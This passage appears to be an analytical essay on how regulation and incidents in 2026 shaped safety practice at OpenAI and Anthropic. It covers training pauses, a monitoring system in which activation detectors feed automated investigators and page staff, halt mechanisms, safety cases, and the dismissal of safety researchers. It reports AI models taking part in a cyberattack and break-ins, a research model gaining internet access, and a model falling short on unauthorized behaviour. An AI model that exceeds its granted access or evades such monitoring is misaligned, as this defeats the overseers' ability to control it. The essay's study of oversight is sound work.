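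OpenAI sends important changes to its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for its models in the EU. The Irish board's oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes is a real addition to the company's structure, but the framework doesn't explicitly let that board stop a launch.

OpenAI makes release decisions under its older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. OpenAI's compliance framework does not change this arrangement. Anthropic also keeps its compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy.

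The new duties have mostly produced paperwork, although some of it is useful to safety staff. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that judgment wrong. If one of those conditions occurs, a researcher can ask for a new assessment. But a title in a compliance document gives little protection. OpenAI's framework lists the head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes, and within about three months the person in that job had moved to narrower work on self-improving AI.

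### Pauses and new reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI's behavior changed more in the second half of 2026 than you would guess from its organization chart. On July 20 it disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after employees saw failures that the company's tests had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

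On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for completing tasks. The company's largest planned run remained on hold.

The same post described a new monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If the investigators find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

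This rule makes pausing the default. Before the Hugging Face attack, staff had seen warning signs and advised that the test could continue. Under the new rule, anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alert is wrong, so safety researchers don't have to prove that the model is dangerous. But researchers whose run is at stake take part in the decision, and OpenAI can change the rule at any time.

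OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This is the clearest increase in safety spending at any of the companies, although the money goes to automated monitoring and not necessarily to more staff.

A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During it, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behavior, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. This is the best public example of safety staff delaying a release.

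Also on September 28, the company proposed that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. It wants this documentation to develop into safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", so the company doesn't claim that its current documents are that rigorous.

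OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, reports that frontier training ran without live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before release. These reviews give safety staff fixed points at which to object. How much the reviews help will depend on whether the company's leaders can overrule the reviewers as easily as they can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

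### The October dismissals

Around the end of the second pause, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to audit the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI said the three dismissed safety team members had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons and didn't connect the dismissals with METR or the attack. It later said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

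The three gave different accounts of what they had been told:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it.
- Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

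They also deny leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to The Information, which reported on the subject on September 1. In the letter, they worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving METR less access, and said current employees had become afraid to speak up.

Nobody outside the company can tell who is right. An employee investigating a cyberattack sees a lot of confidential material, and a company may have good reasons both to punish misuse and to keep the details private. But OpenAI's silence leaves its remaining safety staff unsure what they may say to an outside evaluator, which is a problem even if the company treated all three fairly.

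The law probably wouldn't help them much. SB 53's whistleblower rules don't cover reports to an outside evaluator, so they probably wouldn't protect Korbak if he told METR something OpenAI wanted to keep private, even though OpenAI had invited METR in. A rule like the one that protects Europe's data protection officers would at least have let a court consider whether these three lost their jobs for doing their work.

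On September 30, California subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, and the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals the next day. The investigation evidently didn't make OpenAI reluctant to dismiss people who had worked on the incident. An investigation could make a company more nervous about employees who talk to outsiders, though there is no evidence that this happened here.

### Did regulators cause the changes?

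The dates fit several explanations.

| 2026 | OpenAI's steps | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| July | Pauses access to one model, then some research after the attack | Hugging Face announces the attack; the European Commission begins talks |
| August | Announces a two-week training pause | The EU gains the power to fine on August 2 and sends its first requests on August 24 |
| September | Pauses again; delays GPT-6.1 Astra; proposes safety cases | California investigates and issues a subpoena; the White House obtains a voluntary pledge |
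| October | The dismissals become public; frontier training resumes | The Commission confirms its requests about security and monitoring |
| November | Describes its halt system and new reviews | Advocacy groups sue on November 12, California on November 16 |

If OpenAI's first training pause had ended when the company announced it, the pause began by August 4, within days of the EU gaining its power to fine. Those dates alone don't show that the AI Act caused the pause, because OpenAI had already stopped some research in July and the AI Office hadn't yet sent a formal request. Likewise, OpenAI described its new reviews two days after California sued, which is far too little time to have designed them. It had already published an account of its offline training environment in October.

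The order of events doesn't rule out regulatory pressure as a cause either, since executives may act because they expect an investigation. A pause in August might have been partly an attempt to look responsible before the first letter arrived.

Anthropic faced the same EU rules as OpenAI and had also disclosed break-ins by its models. It paused some evaluations, but argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that had led to OpenAI's August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Since both companies faced the same legal threat, that threat can't by itself explain why only OpenAI stopped training. The size of the incidents might explain it, because the attack involving OpenAI's models was much larger.

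OpenAI's own explanation also suggests that it wasn't responding to regulators. Its August post gives two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking, and doesn't mention a regulator. A company might not want to admit to acting under legal pressure, but OpenAI's fixes match what had gone wrong. It cut off internet access and extended monitoring to tests that hadn't been monitored. A person familiar with the matter also told Axios that the attack had started a broader change in thinking at the labs (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

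Staff pressure probably explains part of the rest, most clearly in the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, CEO Sam Altman also told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with its competitors. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects this to resignations, viral warnings from former researchers, and the break-ins.

Customers and investors give companies reasons to be both more and less cautious. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two companies trying to reassure governments about risk while convincing Wall Street that they were growing fast. Another hacked company would hurt a stock market listing, but so would a long delay. Anthropic's customers had complained that its models were too expensive and refused too many legitimate requests.

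Members of Congress added public pressure but no direct threat of fines. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on August 10 and called its reply insufficient because it hadn't released the logs he wanted (Rep. Casar's office (2026)). On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations (Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026)). That last question could help safety staff, since executives who overrule the committee may have to explain why.

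The private lawsuit came too late to cause either pause. Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, not damages. There is no public evidence that executives feared such a suit earlier, though they might have.

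Regulators most likely had a secondary influence, perhaps on how quickly OpenAI acted and how much it wrote down. California's lawsuit could produce better evidence. If the state obtains messages from July and August, they may show who asked for the first pause and whether anyone mentioned the law.

### What safety staff say

The recent testimony is alarming, but little of it concerns regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers with direct knowledge of the risks feared executives would choose profits over safety.

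Safety staff who felt the law gave them a veto would have less reason to fear this. But people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the article doesn't show how common their views are. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said the company wasn't currently cutting corners on safety, but he feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to accept more risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. If Coxon is right about competition, a more powerful safety team at one company would help less than a rule that bound all the companies.

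No published survey or interview study appears to measure whether regulators give AI safety staff more influence. One of the closest studies is a 2023 survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, answered by 51 of the 92 experts they invited from AI companies, universities and civil society. Nearly all agreed that developers should assess risks before release and allow outside audits, but the survey didn't ask whose view prevails when employees disagree.

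*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. Product launches usually took priority over their work, frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on, and those who raised concerns took a personal risk. This resembles what has since happened at OpenAI, although probably few of the people interviewed worked on catastrophic risk. Interviewing AI safety staff, as Bamberger and Mulligan did with privacy officers, would be far more useful than collecting more resignation letters.

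### The safety researcher and the privacy officer

The two jobs differ in most of the ways that helped privacy officers.

| | Chief privacy officer | AI safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority | An executive, often with a department and a budget | Usually a technical employee who advises |
| Professional body | An association with more than 12,000 members by 2012 | Nothing comparable |
| Legal protection | Little in the United States; strong for data protection officers in Europe | Whistleblower protection for some reports, mainly under SB 53 |
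| Contact with regulators | Routine | Frequent with government testers, but lawyers may handle regulators' questions |

Comparing an executive with a researcher is a little unfair. A head of safety is a closer match in seniority, but Heidecke held that post at OpenAI for only about two years, and his successor works under a vice president. A privacy officer who stayed for a decade had time to build alliances across a company.

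Safety researchers have no professional body, which makes it harder for them to cite competitors' practices to their executives, as privacy officers were able to do. They exchange a lot of technical work, but they can't freely compare how their employers make release decisions. The Frontier Model Forum brings developers together, but its members are companies rather than individuals. Balesni's work with other companies came closer to what privacy officers did, and he lost his job in a dispute over sharing information.

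Safety researchers do have some leverage, because competitors want to hire them. Leike and OpenAI cofounder John Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. An employer that ignores its safety staff may lose people it can't easily replace. The threat of leaving doesn't depend on a regulator, but a researcher who leaves can no longer object internally to the company's next release.

Contact with regulators has improved since 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders asked the Senate for "a clear point of contact" and legal protection for employees (Saunders (2024)). California and the EU now have reporting channels for employees who believe something has gone wrong. Privacy officers, by contrast, talked to regulators as an ordinary part of the job, so they could find out what worried the FTC months before a launch and raise those concerns in a meeting without accusing anyone.
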